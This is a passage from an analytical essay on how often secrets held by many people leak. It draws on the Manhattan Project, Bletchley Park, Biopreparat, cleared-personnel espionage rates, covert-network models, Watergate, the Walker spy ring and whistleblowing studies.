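These cases give a rough idea of how often people say something they shouldn't. The count starts in September 1943. If it covers about two years and an average of 100,000 workers, the rate is roughly 7 cases per 1,000 workers a year. That is nearly 2,000 times Grimes's 4 in a million, and it includes only the slips that security officers heard about. The two rates measure different things, since most of the workers who talked could reveal only fragments of the secret. The gap is still a good indication of how much loose talk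 can occur without exposing a secret.

Wellerstein (2013) judges that the Manhattan Project's worst leak to the press came in March 1944, and reprints the whole article in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. Jack Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, returned from a holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a "forbidden city" called Los Alamos. He gave its approximate location and put its population at 5,000 to 6,000. He named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the scientist in charge, reported that people had heard tremendous explosions, and repeated gossip that no mechanic there could finish a piece of work before passing it to someone else.

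Raper had most of the clues but didn't know what they meant. He wrote that thousands of people believed Oppenheimer was developing chemical weapons. His favourite story was about a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. Local drivers had supposedly felt its effects, though Raper could never find anyone who had heard this from a driver in person.

The army could do little to prevent such an article, because American press censorship was voluntary. The Office of Censorship gave editors lists of prohibited topics and rebuked those who ignored them, but it could not fine anyone. It did stop *Time* magazine from running a follow-up. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

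Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the army commander at Los Alamos, told Groves that his security chief did not think they could have prevented the leak. Thousands of local construction workers had been inside, staff shopped in Santa Fe, and Raper had probably combined the gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Ashbridge also passed on a remark by the former head of the boys' school that had occupied the site, who said everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some kind of scientific project on the hill but lost interest after several months passed and nobody learned more.

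According to History News Network, Wellerstein describes the army's work on a new weapon involving atomic energy as something of an open secret in Washington. On Pozen's scale, the bomb was therefore a fairly shallow secret in the capital and a deep one almost everywhere else.

Wellerstein attributes the project's secrecy partly to luck. An enemy could have found many clues, and Raper's article alone would have justified sending a spy to New Mexico, but the Axis powers seem to have made no use of it. The army's historians credited the workers. Every employee signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, and posters and billboards warned against loose talk. Security officers usually reprimanded employees they caught talking and mentioned the Espionage Act. But as Aftergood notes, the official history gives patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers as the main grounds for discretion,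 along with the argument that publicity would help the enemy.

### The secret that Moscow knew

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the project, but the same historians believed that its security agents had prevented any substantial amount of information from getting out. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes an overlooked page of their history that praises agents who posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, and one who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

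Three of the Soviet Union's spies in the Manhattan Project worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked on the theory of uranium separation before he moved there. Theodore Hall was a physicist still in his teens when he arrived. David Greenglass was an army sergeant in a machine shop, and he later testified that he had not known he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had heard it from her brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who was spying for the Soviet Union, so Soviet intelligence knew the purpose of Greenglass's work before he did. Fuchs and Hall had also both passed information to Moscow before Harry Truman learned the details of the project, when he became president in April 1945.

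Three spies in three years, among 1,000 to 5,000 people who knew the secret, is a yearly rate of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000 per person, or 50 to 250 times Grimes's best-case value. This rate is a minimum, because it counts only the spies who were discovered. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but the public did not hear about Hall until the 1990s, when the American government released Soviet messages that its codebreakers had read decades earlier.

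Soviet spying did not expose the Manhattan Project to the public, because Moscow gained by keeping quiet about what it knew. The project stayed secret from American newspaper readers, who mostly weren't looking for it, but not from the one foreign government that was looking hard and had sympathisers among the scientists. The case is often cited as proof that large organisations can keep secrets, but it supports that claim only for some audiences.

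### Secrets that lasted decades

The American government had to keep the atomic bomb secret for only three years, and it always intended to reveal the bomb by using it. Other projects had to stay secret for much longer.

Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German codes during the Second World War, employed about 10,000 people at its peak. Staff signed the Official Secrets Act, and many never told their husbands or wives about their work. Writers in Poland and France published parts of the story earlier, but most of the British public first heard it in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret* and the government chose not to stop him. The Soviet Union had known since the war, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypted German messages to Soviet intelligence.

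A secret that was kept can be used to set an upper limit on p, which Grimes could not do with secrets that failed. With N knowers over t years, the chance of no leak is about e^(−Npt), which falls below 5% when Npt exceeds 3. Bletchley's 10,000 people kept quiet for about 30 years, or 300,000 person-years. If all of them were knowers, their silence would have been very unlikely with a p above 1 in 100,000. Many of them handled only one step of the work and some died during those years, so the real limit is higher. With 3,000 knowers, it would be about 1 in 30,000. This limit applies only to leaks that would have exposed the secret to the public. Some staff may have told their spouses, and Cairncross passed information to Moscow. Bletchley is also famous for its staff's discretion, so an estimate based on it probably understates how often people leak secrets.

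The details of Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, stayed secret for longer still. The CIA and the Air Force began it in 1958, at first under the cover of a scientific programme called Discoverer, and flew it until 1972. President Clinton declassified the details in 1995. Corona is weaker evidence than those 37 years suggest, because engineers were keeping quiet about cameras and film capsules while outsiders already knew the general idea. Journalists were writing about American spy satellites by the early 1960s, the Soviet Union could track them overhead, and President Carter confirmed in 1978 that the United States used them.

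The remaining case, Biopreparat, was a Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a front of civilian medical research. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, later said it had more than 30,000 staff. Unlike the other three, it was illegal, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons.

| Project | Participants | Estimated knowers | Hidden from the public | How it came out | Who knew earlier |
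|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 500,000, with 125,000 at the peak | 1,000 to 5,000 | 3 years | The US government announced it after bombing Hiroshima | Soviet Union, through spies |
| Bletchley Park | About 10,000 at the peak | Probably thousands | About 30 years | A former officer's book, which the government let through | Soviet Union, through Cairncross |
| Corona | No reliable total | Unknown | 37 years for the details, far less for the general idea | Official declassification | Soviet Union, by tracking satellites |
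| Biopreparat | More than 30,000 | Probably thousands | About 18 years | Defectors, then official admission | Britain and the United States, from 1989 |

In three of the four cases, the government revealed the secret or allowed someone else to, which favours Ellsberg's view that large organisations can keep secrets for years. But in all four, a rival state knew something important before the public did. The estimates of how many people knew each secret are also the least reliable numbers in the table.

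### How often Americans with clearances become spies

Famous cases could mislead in either direction, so a rate for a whole population is useful. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed 209 Americans involved in espionage or closely related crimes. The data come from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre that the government set up after the arrest of John Walker, a navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. Most were convicted spies. The rest include people who defected or died before trial, or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

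Of these people, 138 held a security clearance when they began spying. Another 62 had no clearance, but a third of those worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information. Herbig could not determine the clearance status of the other nine.

The size of the cleared population is harder to establish, because the government produced no full count before 2010. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites estimates of 4.2 million clearances in 1983 and 3.2 million in 1993. GAO (1985), Congress's auditing office, put the number at 4.3 million, excluding CIA and NSA staff. FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives the official 2012 count as 4.9 million and notes that a 2009 GAO estimate had missed nearly half of cleared people. A constant 4 million is a reasonable round figure for the whole period, though it is a guess for the years before 1980.

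| Began spying | Spies with a clearance | Person-years at 4 million cleared | New spies per million cleared people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 132 million | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 40 million | 1.25 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 million | 0.36 |
| Whole period | 138 | 276 million | 0.50 |

The result is about 0.5 per million a year. An average cleared population of 2.5 million would raise it to 0.8 per million, and one of 5 million would lower it to 0.4, so the uncertainty about headcount doesn't matter much. Over a twenty-year career the rate comes to 1 in 100,000, the same as the estimate in the classification appendix, which gave no period. This agreement is weak confirmation because both calculations rely on publicly known spies.

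For the same reason, the rate is a lower bound on how often cleared people turn to spying. Herbig has no doubt that the government has not made some cases public and that others remain undiscovered. Some known cases took decades to become public. Marta Rita Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in 1983, worked for several American government agencies, and the public did not learn of her recruitment until 2013. If only one spy in ten is publicly known, the true rate is 5 per million, slightly above Grimes's figure.

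The rate is also lower because its denominator includes many people with a clearance who never see anything worth selling. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, counted 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information. Only 2.9 million of them had access, and far fewer would have known any particular important secret.

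The rate also leaves out most of the disclosures that would expose a project to the public, including nearly all those that officials make in informal conversations with reporters. Herbig discusses only eight people who leaked, among them Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, and the government rarely prosecuted leaks before 2009.

However, the 209 include 54 people whom the authorities intercepted before they passed anything on, so the rate of successful betrayal is lower. A spy also betrays only some of the secrets they know, so the risk to any single secret could be smaller than the rate suggests.

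The average rate of 0.5 spies per million people a year is much too low for a secret that someone powerful badly wants. At that rate, 5,000 people who knew about the Manhattan Project would have produced 0.0075 spies in three years. Los Alamos had at least three, which is 400 times as many. This is partly because the Soviet Union was then an ally and more Americans sympathised with communism than in later decades. But foreign intelligence services also concentrate on the tiny fraction of cleared people who know the most valuable secrets.

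Herbig's figures also give some evidence about very small groups, because a spy ring is a covert project hidden inside an organisation that is looking for it. The authorities intercepted 26% of the spies before they passed anything on, and another 18% spied for less than a year. But 27% kept going for five years or more. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years. He memorised documents or took notes at work, and she sometimes handed papers to a Cuban agent by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket. They were caught in 2009 after an FBI agent posed as a Cuban contact. Herbig's figures cover only spies who came to light, so the share of all spies with long careers may well be higher.

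### Lawful secrets and patriotic secret-keepers

Most of the evidence so far comes from lawful, government-backed projects that seemed patriotic to the people involved. A machinist who talked about Los Alamos in 1944 would have put American soldiers at risk and gained nothing. Someone who knows about a fraud could protect people and gain something by talking, so the low values of p in this section may not apply when those who know about a project think it is wrong.

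In an essay on secrecy and whistleblowing, Ellsberg argues that patriotism protects wrongful secrets as well. Insiders, he says, presume that a secret exists to keep information from foreign enemies, even when its real purpose is to keep it from Congress or the public, so revealing it feels like treason. He writes that even those who see through this presumption find it very hard to speak out.

In *Secrets*, Daniel Ellsberg recalls having no particular objection to deceiving Congress and the press about foreign policy. He and his colleagues thought that people without clearances could contribute nothing useful and might do harm. He thought less of outsiders when he saw how easily officials fooled them, which made it easier to keep fooling them.

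Steven Aftergood, who ran the FAS project on government secrecy, thought the essay overstated how much secrecy is abused. In an email exchange with Ellsberg (2013), he denied that abuse was the norm or that officials mostly use secrecy to hide crimes and embarrassments. He wrote that people can disagree in good faith about what should be secret, and pointed out that Ellsberg had held back four volumes of the Pentagon Papers to avoid disrupting negotiations.

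If Aftergood is right, most of the secrets that survive are ones their keepers have decent reasons to keep, so Ellsberg's general claim is less relevant to covert wrongdoing than it looks. The nuclear delegation is inconclusive evidence because, although the public was misled, an officer who knew about it could easily have believed that it deterred a Soviet attack. Whether a secret survives seems to depend most on whether the people who know it think it is justified, and those who know American military secrets nearly always do.

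### Biopreparat and the part played by coercion

Biopreparat is the exception because its purpose was illegal under a treaty the Soviet Union had helped write. The government created it within about two years of signing the treaty. Its institutes did some real medical work, which served as cover, while their scientists developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Cleaners and guards may not have known about the weapons, but the researchers who worked on them must have, and none of them told the outside world for about fifteen years.

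Outsiders came close to discovering the wider Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, and Russia did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, made the first important disclosure after defecting to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments did not publish what he told them but pressed the Soviet leadership in private. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

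This is hard to reconcile with the idea that thousands of people cannot keep a guilty secret, but the scientists may not have felt very guilty. Alibek later explained that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly breaking the treaty too, so their work seemed like self-defence. He visited American sites as an inspector in December 1991, found no sign of a weapons programme, and left Biopreparat soon afterwards. Patriotism can apparently keep the members of an illegal project quiet, as it does in a lawful one, for as long as they believe the justification.

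The Soviet state also made revealing secrets very dangerous and almost pointless. The KGB watched the institutes, and a scientist who revealed state secrets faced prison or execution. Relatives could suffer too. No Soviet newspaper would have printed the story before the late 1980s, and few people with such knowledge could travel to a country where a newspaper might print it. Pasechnik escaped because his superiors had let him go to France on business. In *Secrets*, Ellsberg acknowledges that many secrets that come out in the United States would stay hidden in a fully totalitarian country.

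One case isn't enough to separate the effects of fear and belief, and both were weakening by the time Pasechnik and Alibek left. But Biopreparat shows that thousands of people can hide a serious crime for well over a decade when a police state controls their careers, borders and press. A company, or a few people inside one, could still persuade its members that the secret was justified, but it would have far less power to punish those who stopped believing that.

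## The view that organisation matters more than headcount

The first two views disagree about the size of p, the chance that any one person who knows the secret will reveal it. A third group of writers, mostly sociologists, doubts that one number can describe everyone. They think the risk depends on who knows whom, how the members joined and what holds them together, so ten strangers and ten cousins would have very different chances of keeping the same secret.

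The German sociologist Georg Simmel made this case early, in *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906). He accepted the proverb that a secret two people know is no longer a secret, and thought secret societies could protect anything only for a while. But he also argued that people who share a secret would soon lose it if they were just separate individuals, because belonging to a group strengthens each of them against the temptation to tell. The simple model treats people as separate individuals when it multiplies N probabilities together, so on Simmel's account it describes an unusually fragile secret society.

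Members of such a group have to trust each other to keep quiet, which Simmel thought was unusually hard to check. People can see whether a colleague is brave or competent, but a careless moment or a bad mood may be enough for a betrayal. Secret societies therefore trained their members to keep quiet. He writes that the druids of Gaul had to memorise their secret songs without writing them down, which could take twenty years, and that by the time they knew anything worth betraying they had the habit of silence. Other societies divided knowledge by seniority, rather than by task as in the Manhattan Project. They initiated people by degrees, so that new members had little to reveal and formed a buffer around the core.

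Simmel's evidence is anecdotal, and some of it concerns ancient orders that historians know very little about. It is easier to check modern cases for his claim that every quarrel inside a secret society risks betrayal, and that groups without a strong central authority tend to break up.

Bonnie Erickson, a Canadian sociologist, developed the argument in 1981 by comparing several groups, including the prisoners' underground at Auschwitz and marijuana users in the English town of Cheltenham. The Auschwitz network, in which a few people controlled recruitment, was centralised, while the marijuana users' network, in which control was looser, was not. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of research in this field, traces much of the later theorising about how secret groups form along existing ties, such as family and friendship, to Erickson.

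If recruiters choose only people they already trust, p should be lower than it would be among strangers. This also limits whom they can recruit, since they may not already trust anyone with the right skills. Some covert networks also recruit in other ways. Oliver cites a study of people who helped Jews during the Holocaust, which found that some helpers joined through existing ties while others volunteered or were referred. She adds that nobody had properly tested the main theories about how covert networks recruit.

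### What one captured member gives away

Every tie between members is also a lead for an investigator. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) uses bargaining theory to find the best compromise between staying hidden and being able to coordinate, which requires a measure of each.

The information measure captures how easily members can reach each other. It is the number of pairs of members divided by the total number of steps, summed over all pairs, that a message needs to get from one member to the other. If everyone talks directly to everyone else, each pair needs one step and the measure is 1.

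The secrecy measure is the share of the network that stays hidden after the authorities capture one member and identify everyone that member talks to directly. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) gives it as

S = Σ αᵢuᵢ

where αᵢ is the chance that member i is the one captured and uᵢ is the fraction of the group that remains unidentified if so. The best network is the one with the highest product of the two measures.

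Five people who are equally likely to be captured could be organised as a star, a ring or a complete network. In a star, four of them talk only to the fifth, who is in the centre. In a ring, each talks to two neighbours, and in a complete network everyone talks to everyone.

| Network of five | Members exposed by one capture, counting the captive | Secrecy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
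| Star | 5 if it is the centre, otherwise 2 (average 2.6) | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Ring | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Complete | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The star scores highest here because four of its five members would expose only one other person if captured. But this assumes that the authorities always trace a captive's contacts. If they have only a 10% chance of detecting each link, the products become 0.48 for the star, 0.51 for the ring and 0.72 for the complete network, so five people who are good at hiding their conversations do best when they all talk to one another. At a 50% chance, all three networks score 0.40. *Terrorist Network* (2013) gives 50% as the general switching point between the complete network and the star.

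The person at the centre of a star may also attract more attention than the others. The documentation of *R/secrecy.R*, a program that calculates these measures, suggests that equal risk is a fair assumption early in an operation but not later, when well-connected members are more likely to be discovered. If the chance of capture rises with the number of contacts, the star's product falls to 0.23, below the ring's, which stays at 0.27. Lindelauf and colleagues found that reinforced rings and wheels, which are rings with extra ties, did best when risk was assumed to rise in this way.

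These results are of limited use to conspirators because the secrecy measure counts how many members the authorities can identify, not how much of the plan a captive can reveal. If five engineers all know what they did to a product, any of them can reveal it, whatever the shape of their network. The measure also counts only the people whom the first captive exposes. If those people talk too, all five members are exposed by the second round in all three networks, so the advantage of a star or a ring depends on those people keeping quiet.

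Real groups don't seem to design themselves this way. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* describes an analysis that found the cells behind attacks in South East Asia and Madrid grew denser as the attacks approached and did little to reorganise for secrecy. One explanation is that members who feel safe won't bother to reorganise. Oliver doubts that members can even see the shape of their own network, let alone plan it. Crossley, a sociologist who studies covert movements, points out that early researchers expected the need for secrecy to produce particular structures, but field studies have found a variety.

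### Who went to court over the price of turbines

Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner's 1993 study of price-fixing is the best-known attempt to connect a person's position in a secret network with what happened to them. In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment met in secret to divide up orders and agree on bids. The scheme involved about 40 manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, and more than 20 product lines. Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy* calls the meetings a "way of life" in the industry. In February 1961 a judge in Philadelphia jailed seven executives, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million. Geis, in *White Collar Crime*, reports that several defendants were vice-presidents of the two largest firms.

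Baker and Faulkner used archival records, including testimony to a Senate committee, to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and turbines. They then tested whether a person's rank, company and place in the network helped predict the verdict.

According to openscienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, four things significantly raised the chance of a guilty verdict. The most important was being central to the conspiracy, which broadly means having direct contact with many of the others involved. The rest, in descending order of importance, were belonging to a decentralised conspiracy, being a top executive in the centralised one, and being a middle manager.

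More surprisingly, the three conspiracies were organised in the opposite way to what organisation theory predicts. The theory is that complicated work goes best in a decentralised structure and routine work in a hierarchy. Turbines were complex products that required a lot of discussion, yet their conspiracy was the most centralised of the three. Senior people had to take part directly, which left them more exposed. Switchgear and transformers were simpler, so lower-level managers could run the scheme themselves, which separated top executives from the meetings. Baker and Faulkner concluded that secret networks don't follow the same logic of efficiency as legal business.

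The study is good evidence that contacts are dangerous to the person who has them, since every contact is a possible witness. It is weaker evidence about what exposes a conspiracy. All three conspiracies were exposed, so comparing them can show who suffered most afterwards but not what would have kept the secret. The investigation began when an outsider, the public power company Tennessee Valley Authority, complained about identical sealed bids. The network data may also be slightly circular, because witnesses presumably said more about people who were already in trouble, which would make the guilty look better connected than they were.

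Evidence from other cartels doesn't settle which structure is safest. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, used European Commission records to map a cartel in graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces. The cartel was decentralised and few of its possible ties existed, perhaps because the organisers restricted communication for safety. In the three electrical conspiracies, between 23% and 36% of possible ties existed, and Baker and Faulkner thought this disproved the idea that secret networks are sparse. But no agreed threshold separates a sparse network from a dense one. *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment* adds that larger networks nearly always look sparser on this measure, and that most studies map only one kind of tie, usually communication.

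The research supports the claim that structure matters, but it doesn't show which structure to choose. These studies also don't compare how well structure and headcount predict exposure, and the third view depends on that comparison. The better argument for that view is that some small groups leak even though the headcount model predicts almost no leaks among them.

### Watergate

On 17 June 1972 a night watchman noticed tape on a door lock in the Watergate building in Washington and called the police, who arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices. For the next nine months, officials in the White House and President Nixon's re-election campaign hid their part in the affair by paying the burglars to keep quiet and lying to investigators. The burglars' lookout talked to the FBI within weeks, and newspapers published a good deal about the affair, but nobody directing the cover-up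 exposed it during those months.

In January 1973 a jury convicted two of the original defendants, James McCord and Gordon Liddy. The other five had already pleaded guilty. Judge John Sirica, who had a reputation for long sentences, did not believe he had heard the whole story. In March, McCord wrote to him that the defendants had been under political pressure to plead guilty and stay silent, and that witnesses had committed perjury. Sirica read the letter out in court. He then gave the five who had pleaded guilty provisional sentences of up to 40 years and told them he would take any cooperation into account.

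The cover-up collapsed within weeks. In April, White House counsel John Dean, deputy campaign director Jeb Magruder, and Fred LaRue, who had handled much of the hush money, began talking to prosecutors.

With Grimes's best-case value of p, such a small group was extremely unlikely to be exposed. Even with his much higher FBI value, the chance of exposure within nine months was only about 1 in 180, if we guess that thirty people knew. A larger p could explain why someone talked, but not why Dean, Magruder and LaRue all broke in the same month. If each had been equally likely to break in any of the ten months after the burglary, independently of the others, the chance of that would have been 1 in 100.

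They had good reason to hurry. A prosecutor needs the first insider who offers to testify much more than the fourth, so the terms get worse for anyone who waits. Dean served four months, while Liddy, who refused to talk, served more than four years.

Faulkner and Cheney (2013), in *The multiplexity of political conspiracy*, studied who betrayed whom. They made five tables of the relations between each pair of conspirators. One recorded who had worked together on illegal acts, two recorded quarrels before and during the crisis, one recorded the flow of money, and one recorded who testified against whom. They then compared the overlap between two tables with the overlap after shuffling the names at random. The five tables were related, so the conspirators did not choose at random whom to testify against.

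Part of this result is unavoidable, because witnesses can only give useful evidence about people they dealt with. The link with quarrels is more interesting and fits Simmel's warning, but a quarrel during the crisis may have resulted from one person's decision to talk rather than caused it.

### The Walker ring

The navy radioman John Walker sold American naval codes to the Soviet Union from late 1967 until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. His ring lasted about seventeen years and was smaller than the Watergate circle. As Erickson's theory would predict, he recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, his brother Arthur and his son Michael. He also approached his daughter Laura, who was in the army, but she refused.

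Walker's wife, Barbara, found out within about a year. She did not call the FBI until November 1984, some sixteen years later, although he treated her badly and they had divorced in 1976. The office that took her call filed a report and did nothing about it for several months. She did not know that Michael had joined the ring, and later said she would not have called if she had.

Whitworth had nearly exposed the ring earlier that year. He wrote to the FBI under a false name, offering information about a spy ring in return for immunity, and then broke off contact.

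Apart from Walker, five people knew about the spying for a combined total of roughly forty years before Barbara's call. One report in forty person-years gives a p of about 1 in 40, or 1 in 20 if Whitworth's letters count as a second leak. Those values are about 6,000 and 12,000 times Grimes's best case. They are surely too high for small groups in general, because this ring is famous for having failed, but they show how poorly a p estimated from the NSA's staff applies to a family.

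Personal ties both protected Walker's spying and put it at risk. They gave him recruits who would not report him, and probably helped to keep Barbara quiet while her children were young. But they also meant that she knew about the spying without being a committed member, and after the divorce Walker had little influence over her. By contrast, Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who spied for Cuba for 30 years, remained married and kept silent.

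An explanation this flexible deserves some suspicion. If family ties explain both why the ring lasted and why it fell, nobody in 1970 could have used them to predict how long it had left. The third view is usually better at explaining a secret's fate afterwards than at predicting it.

The two cases differ more clearly in the legal pressure that participants faced. When the Watergate cover-up began, five of the conspirators' associates were already under arrest, and within a year prosecutors could offer each conspirator a reason to confess. Nobody investigated Walker for seventeen years, so his accomplices had little to gain by confessing, and doing so would have sent them to prison. Whitworth tried to arrange such an offer for himself but lost his nerve.

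The ring's behaviour after the arrests supports this reading. Walker pleaded guilty and agreed to testify against Whitworth in a deal that got his son Michael a lighter sentence. Michael received 25 years and Whitworth 365. The ring had the same members and ties as before, but it still broke once prosecutors had something to offer. Those ties mainly determined whom Walker would testify against.

### Why knowers do not act independently

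In Watergate, the same legal pressure led several people to talk in the same month. A small calculation shows how much this kind of dependence between disclosures changes the simple model's results.

A hypothetical project has ten guilty knowers. In a quiet year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking. Once every twenty years, on average, the authorities arrest someone connected with the project, and that year each knower's chance of talking rises to 1 in 3. Averaged over all years, each knower's yearly chance of talking, p, is about 1.8%. With that p, the simple model gives a 16% yearly chance of at least one leak. The correct figure is 5.9%, because the leaks are concentrated in the years with an arrest, when the secret is almost certain to get out and three or four people talk on average.

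| Change to the group | Yearly risk if knowers act independently | Yearly risk if they react to the same arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten knowers | 16% | 5.9% |
| Five knowers | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| Ten knowers, arrests half as often | 8.9% | 3.4% |

Halving the group nearly halves the risk when people act independently, but cuts it by less than a fifth when they react to the same arrests. In the second case, halving the chance of an investigation would reduce the risk more than halving the group. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an investigation would probably expose even a small group. This is the clearest way in which organisation and circumstances can matter more than the number of people.

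The model still leaves out how one confession can lead to others. Silence protects a conspirator only while the others stay silent too. Once McCord had talked, Dean and Magruder had to assume that prosecutors would soon have evidence against them, and each could see that the other might reach a deal first. Even a false rumour of a confession can have this effect.

Katyal (2003), in the *Yale Law Journal*, treats breaking trust between conspirators as one function of American conspiracy law. Conspirators who fear betrayal have to watch each other and compartmentalise information, both of which make the project harder to run. This is the same trade-off Lindelauf describes, except that the law makes each tie between members more dangerous.

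Shared guilt helps keep a group silent, though apparently only until someone in authority can offer leniency. A member who has committed a serious crime cannot report the others without confessing, and the longer the project runs, the more each member has to confess. Oliver describes research by Paolo Campana and Federico Varese on groups whose members commit acts of violence together. Each member then knows something damaging about the others, and the need to hide it cuts them off from outsiders. The hush money in Watergate probably had a similar effect, because everyone who handled it committed a crime and had a new reason to keep quiet, but it also gave prosecutors more people to threaten.

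Shared guilt does not deter someone from talking if they know the secret but have done little wrong. Barbara Walker had much less to lose from an investigation than her former husband did, and prosecutors never charged her. A small group can implicate all its members, but it is harder to implicate a spouse who works out what is going on or a colleague who opens a file by mistake.

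## How often people who know of wrongdoing report it

Many people who know about wrongdoing, like Barbara Walker, took little or no part in it. If such people usually report what they know, a wrongful secret should be much harder to keep than a lawful one like Bletchley Park. Researchers' estimates of how often they do range from 9% to 90%.

Those figures vary partly because studies differ on what counts as a report. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) uses a 1985 definition, under which a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses its illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. This includes telling a supervisor but not telling a husband, although that is still a leak. Members of a covert project have most to fear from people who go to a regulator or a newspaper, but most of the available figures don't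 separate these from people who only told their manager.

### What people predict and what they do

In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment on 149 students at a Dutch university. An experimenter told each student about a study of sensory deprivation that had made earlier volunteers panic and hallucinate. He asked the student to write a message recommending the study to other students, calling it "exciting" and "incredible" and leaving out the harm. Students could leave a note for the ethics committee in a mailbox in the room.

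Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message, 21 (14%) refused and 14 (9%) reported the experimenter. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other people and asked what they would do. Nearly two-thirds said they would report the experimenter, and only 4% said they would write the message.

The rate in a real workplace could be higher or lower than 9%. Reporting was easier for the students because they had no job to lose and the mailbox was right there. But they had not yet seen anyone come to harm, and they had only a short time to think, whereas someone who works on a covert project has months or years to change their mind.

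Fischer and Gollwitzer compared reporting rates across several kinds of study, counting only people who had seen the wrongdoing or had imagined seeing it.

| Method | Wrongdoing | People | Share who reported it, or said they would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Various, in a 2022 dissertation | 724 | 88% |
| Imagined | The sensory deprivation message | 138 | 65% |
| Remembered | Illegal or wasteful activity at US government agencies | 3,770 | 47% |
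| Remembered | Various, at a large military base | 1,224 | 26% |
| Staged | A researcher asks for false data | 295 | 32% |
| Staged | The sensory deprivation message | 149 | 9% |
| Played for money | A manager takes money from a charity | 88 | 38% |
| Played for money | A manager takes money from the public | 471 | 33% |

Reporting rates are highest in studies where people only have to imagine reporting, which makes them look good without requiring any sacrifice. In the games, about a third of people were willing to give up some of their own money, as they had to do to report the manager. As Fischer and Gollwitzer acknowledge, the studies differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

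Reporting rates in the two staged experiments also differ by a factor of three. In the experiment about false data, a questionnaire asked the students whether anyone had asked them to do something objectionable, so they only had to answer honestly. In the other, they had to decide to write a note. If that explains the difference, an investigator who questions staff individually will hear of much more wrongdoing than one who waits for complaints.

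### What employees tell surveys

Reporting rates are much higher in surveys of employees than in the mailbox experiment. The largest survey is the *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American organisation that studies workplace ethics. It covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65% had observed misconduct in the past year and 72% of those had reported it. The reporting rate ranged from 49% in Japan to 90% in India.

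ECI (2025) put the share of American employees who reported wrongdoing they knew of at 64% in 2023, down from 75% in 2017. Gallup found a lower rate when it asked 21,543 American employees a similar question in May 2024. Of the 23% who had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour in the past year, 43% said they had reported it (Kemp, *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*).

The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of this difference. ECI covers 26 specific types of misconduct, and a list like that reminds people of incidents they would otherwise forget. In ECI's survey, twice as many Americans said they had observed misconduct as in Gallup's. Someone who saw several kinds of misconduct and reported only one may also count as having reported.

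Both surveys are poor guides to how people treat a serious secret. Gallup's definition of unethical behaviour runs from disparaging a colleague to securities fraud, and employees can report a rude colleague at little risk. People can also claim to have reported something when they did not, or forget incidents they ignored. An employee who took part in the misconduct may not mention it. ECI's survey could also understate reporting, because it covers only people who currently have a job and so misses whistleblowers who were dismissed and have not found another.

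The surveys are more useful for explaining why people stay silent. Employees gave Gallup several reasons for not reporting: 22% thought nobody would act, 20% feared retaliation, and 9% had reported something before and regretted it. The fear of retaliation has some basis, since 49% of those who reported misconduct in ECI's 2023 American data said they had experienced it. That figure relies on the employees' own judgement and includes being left out by colleagues as well as being fired. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans for Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, a third said that fear of the consequences would stop them reporting.

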